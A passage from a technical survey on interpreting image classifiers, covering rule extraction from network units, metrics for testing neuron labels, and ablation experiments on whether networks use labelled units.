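The network's own dense layers have 59,134 parameters and an error only about one point lower than that of the oblique tree.

The trees that split on single activations could choose any threshold, and a different one at every node, but still made almost twice as many errors as the oblique tree. On these images, better thresholds alone would therefore not have matched the oblique tree, which did better because it combined evidence from many activations.

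Hada and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger network, a VGG16 for 16 ImageNet classes, which had a test error of 6.8%. An oblique tree with 39 nodes that used 1,366 of the 8,192 activations had an error of 7.9%, and one with 31 nodes that used 408 activations had an error of 9.6%. A standard tree had 1,381 nodes and an error of 21.2%.

Hada and colleagues plotted how often the network and the tree agreed on each class, and the match looks close, but they gave no overall fidelity score. For the tree with 39 nodes, the error rates alone are consistent with any fidelity from 85.3% to 98.9%. They concede that interpreting an imitation is not the same as interpreting the network. To address this, they took the unchanged network and switched off every activation that the tree does not use, and it classified about as well as before. This shows that the selected activations are sufficient,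 but not that the dense layers combine them as the tree does.

The trees have few tests, but each test uses many activations, between 32 and 219 in the tree for clothes. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán map the parts of the image that each test depends on, rather than naming the units. The test that separates sneakers from bags depends mostly on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. When they drew the missing corner on a bag that the network had misclassified as a shoe, both the network and the tree classified it correctly. Although this was only one image, it tested the explanation on the original network.

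### Staircases with 100 steps

A staircase function rounds each value to one of a fixed number of levels. If a network receives only the rounded values, its output can change only when an input crosses the edge of a step, so those edges are the only cut-offs a rule needs. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) puts a layer with 100-step staircase functions in front of an image classifier.

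The conditions in their rules refer to pixel values and to the output of a separate network that estimates the probability of each class from a small patch, not to convolutional units. For instance, a rule for the digit 0 requires this network to give one patch a probability above 67.65% of being part of a 0.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Happy or other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
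| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Reported fidelity | 99.1% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
| Test images that match no rule | 2.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| Fidelity on the other images | 99.0% | 69.0% | 89.9% |

Boutay and colleagues count an image that matches no rule as an agreement with the network. The last row excludes those images, which lowers fidelity on CIFAR-10 by more than seven points. The average CIFAR-10 rule covers only about six of the 50,000 training images. Each rule is easy to read, but there are 22,233 of them, too many for anyone to read to learn how the classifier works. Some individual conditions are also puzzling, such as a rule for trucks that requires one patch to resemble part of a frog.

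### Rules from vision transformers

Instead of applying convolutional units, a vision transformer divides the image into patches, repeatedly mixes information between all of them, and classifies the image from a summary of 768 numbers. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replaced the final classifier with a layer of 128 neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They then retrained the transformer with three losses:

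- A contrastive loss makes the outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of other classes.
- An entropy loss pushes each output towards 0 or 1. An output of 0.5 costs 0.69, whereas 0.9 costs 0.33 and 0.99 costs 0.06.
- A sparsity loss keeps most outputs near 0.

After training, the outputs were rounded, and the algorithm used in NeSyFOLD learned rules from them. On the seven datasets, the rules averaged 98% accuracy with about 12 conditions, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary transformer. On ten kinds of room, the rules reached 94% and the ordinary transformer 76%.

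These results show that a model can classify images accurately with very few binary values. The comparison with the ordinary transformer does not isolate the effect of binarisation on accuracy, because that transformer had a different final layer and was trained differently. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary classifier on the 128 outputs before rounding. Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity because their model has no other classifier for the rules to match.

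The labels are much less convincing. In the program for desert roads, forest roads and streets, the only rule for streets is "food cart → street". The program is 99% accurate, so the "food cart" neuron must be active on nearly every street photograph, although few streets have a food cart. In the program for ten kinds of room, one rule assigns an image to "waiting room" if a "bed" neuron is active and a "bathtub" neuron is not.

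Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some labels mislead, and attribute this to transformer neurons mixing several concepts. The contrastive loss used in training is a simpler explanation for at least some of the errors. It rewards neurons for responding alike to all images of a class, so, like the sparsity loss, it encourages class detectors. A labelling method that can choose only among objects will then mislabel these detectors.

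### Fidelity and readability

The methods used different images and networks, so readers cannot rank them by the scores in this table, but the scores show what each method offers a reader.

| Method | Convolutional layers | Match with the network | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp, roads | Retrained | 90% fidelity | 36 rules over 12 units |
| Sparsity loss with random units | Retrained | 87% fidelity on average | 17 conditions on average |
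| Oblique tree, clothes | Unchanged | Error about one point higher | 11 sums of 32 to 219 activations |
| 100-step staircase | Trained with rounded inputs | 69% to 99% where a rule applies | 1,825 to 22,233 rules |
| Binary layer in a transformer | None; transformer retrained | No separate classifier to match | 12 conditions on average |

For a network already in use, the oblique tree is the best-supported choice because it leaves the network unchanged and loses little accuracy. However, it makes labelling harder. In a true-or-false rule, "crowd" only has to be correct above and below one threshold, but a weighted sum also uses the strength of the activation, so the name has to describe the unit at every activation level. Even Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, which use several concepts per unit, predict activations only roughly, and a single name would usually do worse.

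An oblique tree would be easier to read and would need fewer labels if each test summed fewer activations. In the experiment with VGG16, cutting the number of activations from 1,366 to 408 raised the error by only 1.7 points. Limiting each test to five whole units, and measuring fidelity as well as error, would show whether the tree can be as readable as a rule program without losing its advantage.

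## Scoring a label against the unit's activations

A label such as "crowd" predicts which images activate a unit, so anyone can test it on new images. The result depends heavily on the score. Many common scores do not distinguish a correct label from one that is far too broad or too narrow, and researchers have used those scores to confirm labels. The tests below check only whether a label describes a unit's activations. Finding out whether the network uses the unit requires an intervention.

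### Two lists and a score

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that almost all published tests have the same form, which they call NeuronEval. In this form, a metric turns two lists into one number. The first list gives the unit's activation on each probing image, and the second gives the probability that the labelled concept is present in each image, according to annotators, raters or a model. Network Dissection fits this form with pixels in place of images. Showing raters a unit's top images also fits, except that the raters fill in the concept list only for those images.

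If both lists contain only true or false, three simple scores are

recall = images with both ÷ images that activate the unit
precision = images with both ÷ images that show the concept
IoU = images with both ÷ images with either

Some papers, including the one by Yan and colleagues, swap the names "recall" and "precision", so it helps to check the formula before comparing figures.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active only on the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

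| Label | Images showing it | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" a perfect score, because every image of a dog or cat activates the unit. IoU is the only one of the three metrics that scores "pet" higher than all the other labels.

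Both errors occur with real units. If the crowd unit also responds to railings, the label "crowd" is too narrow, and precision won't reflect the error. If the unit responds to crowds in streets but not in stadiums, the label is too broad, and recall won't reflect the error.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of the metrics. Both tests start with a unit and its correct label. The missing-labels test deletes each "present" entry in the concept list with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds "present" entries at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change.

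Most metrics fail on rare concepts. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit's state matches the concept's presence. AUC is the chance that an image activating the unit has a higher concept value than one that does not, counting ties as half. Inverse AUC is the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than an image without it. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and the unit is active on exactly those ten, all three metrics equal 1.

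| Metric | Correct label | Half the entries missing | Twice as many entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because at least 9,980 images have neither the concept nor an active unit, and these dominate the score. AUC is similarly insensitive to extra entries, and inverse AUC to missing ones.

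The researchers ran both tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. The first two columns of figures below give the share of real units for which the score fell.

The last column comes from a separate experiment on units whose function is known, mostly output neurons. The researchers paired every unit with every candidate label and checked whether the metric ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

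| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Ranking of known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | | | |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1-score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| **Borderline** | | | |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Weighted mutual information | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
| **Fail** | | | |
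| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random images | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random images | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |
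| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting each list's average, so it changes when a unit's activations all rise by a constant. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off for "present" varies.

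The "top-and-random" rows show that the choice of images can make a good metric worse. In those rows, half of the images were among those that activated the unit most strongly, and half were random. This sampling saves work, but it makes correlation behave much like recall.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement for a score. IoU passes, but it was hardly better than precision at ranking units whose concepts are known, probably because converting activations to true or false discards information and no single cut-off suits every unit. Correlation did best, although the known units were output neurons, which may differ from units inside the network. The test's random edits seem to be a fair substitute for real mistakes, since replacing a concept with a real broader category gave nearly the same results as adding random entries.

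For a unit in a rule program, the loss from thresholding is no objection to IoU, because the rule applies a threshold too.

### Longer labels and NeSyFOLD's adherence score

The adherence score that Padalkar and colleagues use for NeSyFOLD is a form of recall, because it covers only images on which a unit is active. An image counts as a success if it shows at least one concept from the label, so adding a concept to the label can raise the score but never lower it. This explains why adherence rose as the labels grew longer.

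In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 100 activate a unit. A cabinet appears in 150 of the photographs, including 60 of those 100. A cabinet, door or wall appears in 900, including 97 of those 100.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets | 60% | 40% | 0.32 |
| Cabinets, doors or walls | 97% | 11% | 0.11 |

The longer label would win on adherence, although it describes nine photographs out of ten and predicts almost nothing about the unit.

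Units retrained with Elite BackProp had higher adherence overall than ordinary units despite having shorter labels, so label length does not explain every difference. This suggests that their active areas really were more consistent. But the score also excludes conditions with "not", so beds that the bed unit missed did not affect the score of a rule such as "not bed, bathtub → bathroom".

### What Concept Induction confirmed

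The procedure for Concept Induction has the opposite bias. It measures precision, which favours labels that are too narrow. Dalal and colleagues search Google Images for a unit's label and run the results through the network. They confirm the label if at least 80% of these target images activate the unit, regardless of how many other images also activate it. They call the 80% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary", but the larger problem is that any activation above zero counts, so they would confirm any label for a unit that is active on every image.

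The researchers confirmed the label "building" for a unit that was active on 89% of target images and on 72% of images found with other labels. On images they had held back for a statistical test, the unit's activations did not differ significantly between the two groups.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure with a different network and ten kinds of scene from another dataset. It confirmed the labels of 32 of 64 units in a dense layer. The table shows four of them. The last column gives recall, calculated by assuming that the concept appears in 5% of images.

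| Label | Target images that activate the unit | Other images that activate the unit | Activating images that show the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% | 17% |
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% | 15% |
| Snowy mountain | 95% | 53% | 9% |
| Fence | 99% | 78% | 6% |

If 50 of 1,000 images show snowy mountains, the snowy-mountain unit would activate for about 47 of them and for about 499 of the other 950. A reader who takes "snowy mountain" in an explanation to mean that the image shows one would therefore be wrong about ten times out of eleven. For fences, an active unit raises the probability that the image shows one only from 5% to 6%. Some of the images counted as lacking a concept may actually show it, since a search for "snow, mountain" surely finds snowy mountains, but it is unlikely that half of them do.

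Sen Sarma and colleagues also tested whether target images activate each unit more strongly than other images do, and 29 of the 32 units passed, including the fence unit. Dividing their statistic, the Mann–Whitney U, by the number of pairs of images gives inverse AUC, so the test also fails to detect labels that are too narrow. It can show that a unit tends to respond more to fences, but not that an image contains a fence whenever the unit is active.

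"Snowy mountain" and "skyscraper" were also two of the network's ten classes. Six of the confirmed units are labeled only "snowy mountain", and two are labeled only "skyscraper". Because this layer is so close to the output, these units may simply detect the class, as the units retrained with a sparsity loss do.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), from the group behind Concept Induction, measures how often images without a concept activate the unit labelled with it as the threshold rises. For the building unit, 72% of images without buildings produced an activation above zero. The share fell to 40%, 12% and 2% at thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's maximum activation. The main results don't include how many buildings the unit still detects at those thresholds.

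Requiring several units to be active at once also helped. One skyscraper unit was active on 99% of skyscrapers and 55% of other images. Four units were active together on 81% of skyscrapers and 13% of other images.

However, Dalal and colleagues misinterpret these shares. The buffet unit was active above 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a buffet. Then about 121 of the other 980 activate the unit. Even if all 20 buffet images also activate it, 121 of 141 detections are wrong, or 86%. The share of images without a buffet that activated the unit also rose to 25.8% on new photographs from ADE20K, whose annotations the researchers had completed.

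### Generated test images

Searching the web or annotating photographs is slow, and some labels have no ready-made images. *CoSy* generates them instead. A text-to-image model makes about 50 pictures of the label, and a set of ordinary photographs serves as a control. Two scores compare the unit's average-pooled activations on the two sets:

AUC = share of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation
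MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images

If two generated images have activations of 3 and 4, and four control images have 0, 1, 2 and 5, the generated image has the higher activation in six of the eight pairs, so AUC is 0.75. The mean activations are 3.5 for the generated images and 2 for the controls, and the controls' standard deviation is 2.16, so MAD is (3.5 − 2) / 2.16 = 0.69. CoSy's AUC is the inverse AUC of the table above.

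The method passed a basic check on output neurons. For four ImageNet networks, true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the ranges overlapped heavily.

The benchmark then compared labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage on this measure because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect came first on MAD. MILAN's low score is partly due to the image-generation step, because labels such as "similar patterns" and "white areas" are too vague to produce useful images.

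The test has a deeper limit because its control photographs are not annotated. Some of them show the concept, but the test treats them all as if they did not. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the concept list is therefore incomplete from the start, so such a test has to use metrics that ignore missing entries. These metrics do not penalise labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of dalmatians may activate it as strongly as pictures of dogs in general, and "dalmatian" would score just as well as "dog". Comparing the label with random class names does not reveal this problem, because random names are too easy to beat.

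Labels that score well on generated images can also fit photographs poorly. When Bouanani and colleagues compared labelling methods with several vocabularies, the average AUC on generated images ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. For the same labels, the correlation with activations on held-out photographs was 23% to 28%. With the richest vocabulary, the method with the highest AUC was not the one with the highest correlation.

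Generated images are still useful for measuring precision, which is half of the test. For language-model neurons, Huang and colleagues measured precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, then combined the two into an F1-score. The same approach would work for images, with raters or annotations used to measure recall.

### Asking raters about more than the top images

Computing a correlation requires knowing whether the concept is present in all kinds of images, which is expensive to find out. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people rate every probing image for one label would cost about $600. They reduced the cost with importance sampling. A model related to CLIP first estimates which images contain the concept. Raters then see mostly images for which the activation and this estimate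 together have a large effect on the correlation. To correct the bias this selection introduces, each rating is weighted by the inverse of the image's chance of being selected. Top-and-random sampling lacks this correction. The method needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same error.

Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, which matters greatly for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images show a crowd, a single rater will report about 87 of those and 1,287 of the others. A majority vote of three helps less than one might expect. If two of three raters report a crowd, the probability that there is one is

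(0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13) ÷ (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.13² × 0.87) ≈ 0.06

The majority vote would count this image as a crowd. Even if all three raters agree, the probability is only 0.75. The researchers therefore used such probabilities instead of votes in the concept list, which cut the number of ratings by another factor of about five. Their full comparison cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000, and Linear Explanations had the best labels overall.

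### How far chance can mislead

Any score from a finite set of images is an estimate, and the best of many labels may have scored highest by chance. Yan and colleagues bound both effects. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a concept that fits part of a network rather than a network that fits a concept. This lets them use the standard mathematics of generalisation.

For a single label, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the accuracy on all images of that kind. To cover a vocabulary of N labels at once, they divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the labels. With n images, every label's measured accuracy is then within this margin of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

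margin = √( ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n )

With 1,000 concepts (N), 10,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 2N ÷ δ is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is 10.6. Dividing that by 20,000, twice the number of images, gives 0.00053, and the square root is about 0.023.

For IoU, n includes only images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. If that is 7% of 10,000 images, n is 700 and the margin is the square root of 10.6/1,400, or about 0.087. For inverse AUC, n falls to the number of images multiplied by the concept's frequency and by 1 minus that frequency.

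| Metric | Images that count | Margin, best of 1,000 labels | Margin, one label fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| IoU, unit or concept in 7% of images | 700 | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Inverse AUC, concept in 1% of images | 99 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The guarantee for the winning label is half as tight, because its score may be too high by the full margin while the truly best label's score is too low by the same margin. The winner's true accuracy is therefore within about 0.046 of the best in the vocabulary, and its true IoU is within about 0.17 of the best.

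Accuracy has the tightest margin but is the least useful metric here. If a unit is active in 0.1% of images and its concept appears in exactly those images, the correct label has an accuracy of 1, and a label that never applies has 0.999. The difference of 0.001 is too small to detect with a margin of 0.023. Simulations by Yan and colleagues confirm that accuracy converges fastest, but this doesn't help when its value hardly depends on the label.

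Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Vocabulary size has little effect, as going from 1,000 labels to 20,000 raises the accuracy margin only from 0.023 to 0.026. The last column of the table shows an easier way to reduce the margin, which is to choose the label on one set of images and score it on another. The second set then tests a single label, so the margin doesn't need to be doubled.

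The bound assumes that the images are independent samples of the kind of image people will use the explanation on. The millions of pixels in Network Dissection do not count as millions of samples, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The bound also does not cover mistakes in the annotations. A label can be close to the best in the vocabulary and still be bad if the vocabulary has no good label for the unit.

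### Sets of labels from resampled images

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on the particular probing images. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labelling method:

1. Draw as many images as the probing dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the unit using this resampled dataset.
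3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "crowd" is the chosen label in 70 runs, "audience" in 20, "market" in 7 and "street" in 3, the set is "crowd", "audience" and "market". Repeating the labelling adds little computing time because the activations stay the same. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30%.

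The table gives the average share of runs won by the most frequent label, followed by the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67%, 3.1 labels | 79%, 2.1 labels |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 51%, 5.9 labels | 91%, 1.3 labels |
| ConvNeXt | 54%, 5.6 labels | 28%, 7.0 labels |

Even on ResNet-50, a different draw of images would often have produced a different label. Publishing only the winner hides this.

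Yan and colleagues add a theorem on the probability that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is in the vocabulary and that its true score exceeds every other label's by some fixed amount. Both assumptions can easily fail. In the bollard classifier, the crowd unit responds to any cluster of upright shapes. If the vocabulary has "crowd" but no word for such shapes, "crowd" may score highest in all 100 runs, and the set will be perfectly stable but wrong. The second assumption can fail because near-synonyms such as "crowd" and "audience" can have similar scores. With the IoU margin of 0.087, the right label would need a lead of about 0.17 for the theorem to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in a single run.

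The probability is also doubtful. The success and error rates are swapped between the theorem's formula and the one in its proof. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. The set is a good measure of stability, but "95 of 100 runs" does not establish a 95% chance that it contains the right concept.

### A protocol for one unit in a rule

Someone who wants to use "crowd" as a condition in a rule can test it in six steps:

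1. **Fix what "active" means.** Use the rule's own summary of the feature map and its own threshold.
2. **Hold out images.** They should come from the setting where people will use the explanation, and they should play no part in choosing the label, the threshold or the rules.
3. **Record the concept without looking at the activations.** Use annotations or several raters, and include images that leave the unit inactive. If there are too many to rate, sample them and correct for the sampling.
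4. **Report recall and precision together with a metric that passes both tests.** Correlation or IoU will do. If the explanation uses weighted sums instead of thresholds, correlate the concept with the continuous activations.
5. **Score other labels on the same unit.** Include random concepts of similar frequency, the runners-up from the labelling step, and the names of the classes.
6. **Score the same label on other units.** Random units from the same layer show how special this one is.

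The figures below are invented. A crowd unit is active on 800 of 2,000 held-out photographs of streets, forest roads and desert roads.

| Label | Photographs showing it | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 300 | 270 | 34% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Random concept | 300 | 120 | 15% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Street | 667 | 640 | 80% | 96% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

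"Crowd" scores well above the random concept, whose IoU of 0.12 shows that chance alone can produce a score well above zero. The 90% precision of "crowd" would also pass Concept Induction's confirmation step. But "street" fits better, with an IoU 0.44 higher, a gap much larger than the sampling margins of about 0.05. The unit is closer to a street detector than a crowd detector, so the rule "crowd and not grass → street" would be nearly circular.

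Even if "crowd" had scored highest, the sixth step could still have counted against it. If dozens of other units in the layer also reach a correlation of 0.43 with crowds, the label fits them as well as it fits this unit, and a rule that assigns it to only one of them is misleading.

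## Intervening on units to test what the network uses

A crowd unit can pass every test of its label and still have no effect on the decision, as in the kerb classifier. Recording activations cannot show this, no matter how many images the researcher uses. To find out, the researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the decision changes.

A researcher can change the concept in the image and watch the unit, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did when they erased volcanoes and steam trains from photographs. This tests the unit's label more strictly than a score on ordinary photographs does, because it can separate crowds from the pavements and shopfronts that usually appear with them. A researcher can also change the unit and watch the output, which tests whether the network uses the unit. The kerb classifier would pass the first test and fail the second, and the bollard classifier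 would do the opposite.

### How to switch off a unit

Researchers usually test use by ablation, which takes four steps:

1. Run the network on an image and save its score for every class.
2. Run it again as far as the unit's layer, and replace every number in the unit's feature map.
3. Continue through the remaining layers without retraining anything.
4. Compare the two sets of scores, and repeat with many images.

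A test that switches off a unit should compare the network's new output with its original output, not with the correct class. If switching off the unit turns a wrong answer into a right one, the network was using that unit.

It is hard to choose what should replace a unit's feature map. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes the information the unit contributed about the image, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then process the image as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

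| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | An inactive unit | Zero may be a very unusual value for this unit |
| Mean | The unit's average feature map | Few images may produce the average |
| Resampled | The unit's feature map from another image | The map carries evidence about the other image |
| Optimal constant | The fixed value that changes the output least | Finding the value takes extra training |

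The ten activations used earlier (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 and 12) show how zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling differ. Two of the ten images produce an activation of 0, but none produces the mean, 4. If a later neuron computes max(0, activation − 8), it always outputs 0 when given the mean, but with resampled values it outputs 2 or 4 for a fifth of the draws, and 0.6 on average. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also distinguishes mean ablation, which averages the activations, from resampling, which averages the effects and so needs many draws.

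The result of mean ablation also depends on which images are used to compute the mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference images. For example, a crowd unit might have an activation of 10 on every street image and 1 on all other images. If the researcher computes the mean from street images alone, the mean is 10, and setting the unit to that value on a street image changes nothing.

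Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, in a task where it completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero. The optimal constant carries no information about the input, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. Zero ablation therefore made most components look far more important than they were.

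These were whole blocks of a language model, though, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for such components. In a convolutional network that replaces negative totals with zero, a unit outputs zero when it detects nothing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that setting units of such a network to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. Zero also has the advantage of always counting as false for a condition in a rule program.

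### Do selective units matter?

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the ones a network relies on. They measured how selective each unit is for one class:

selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

Here m is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on streets and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

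Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may mislead.

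This is a serious warning for anyone who picks units because their top images look alike. But the loss was averaged over all classes, so it could hide a large effect on one of them. They also measured selectivity for classes, not concepts, and say the result may not carry over to concepts. A grass unit active on both forests and deserts would have low selectivity for either class, even if its name were accurate.

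Researchers also dispute whether networks need selective units at all. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablation cannot settle this, because it shows only what an already trained network depends on. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos that penalised selectivity during training. The networks did not need it, and in some cases did better without it. However, someone explaining a particular network only needs to know whether that network uses its selective units, and it may use a crowd unit even if another network could work without one.

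### Looking at one class at a time

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. They switched off a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Overall accuracy can hide such losses because a drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points.

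Switching off units other than the bed unit also caused large drops in accuracy. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when switched off, and one waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. The largest of 365 drops, one per class, will always look large, so it should be compared with a baseline. Zhou and colleagues got one by rotating the layer and switching off random mixtures of units instead of single units. The largest drops from these mixtures were smaller, even though they were also picked from 365 classes.

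Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the overlap between units and concepts in three networks, then used it to predict which class would be harmed most by ablating each unit in two other networks. It was right for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Because the concept scores come from activations alone, this is good evidence that what a unit responds to is related to what it does, though the two are far from the same. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop for any class when the unit is ablated, and notes that many selective units were unimportant.

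A class rarely depends on one unit alone. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most damaging units one after another, the affected class lost about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the idea to a VGG16 trained on the same 365 scenes. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much zeroing each one hurt a class on the training images, then removed groups of them and tested on new images. For ski resorts, the results were:

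| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, near chance, while keeping only those 20 units lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each class.

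The evidence about the labels is weaker. The four most important units for ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree, which all fit the scene. But the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them did and read the labels afterwards, and people can find a connection between a class and many sets of four nouns. A stricter test would show people only the labels and ask them to guess the class.

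Bau and colleagues also changed the pixels of a ski resort photograph imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those important to the old and new classes. This supports the claim that the network uses these units, since their activations changed along with the classification. It also counts against the labels as descriptions of what the units detect, because the snow unit's activation fell even though the photograph still showed snow.

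### Choosing units by their labels first

The same paper contains a better experiment, though on a network that generates pictures instead of classifying them. The researchers first chose the 20 units that best matched trees, then switched them off. Over 10,000 generated pictures of churches, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. They also forced the 20 units that best matched doors to turn on. Doors appeared on buildings, particularly where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of a unit can therefore depend heavily on what else is active, and a rule that treats each condition as a switch has to allow for this.

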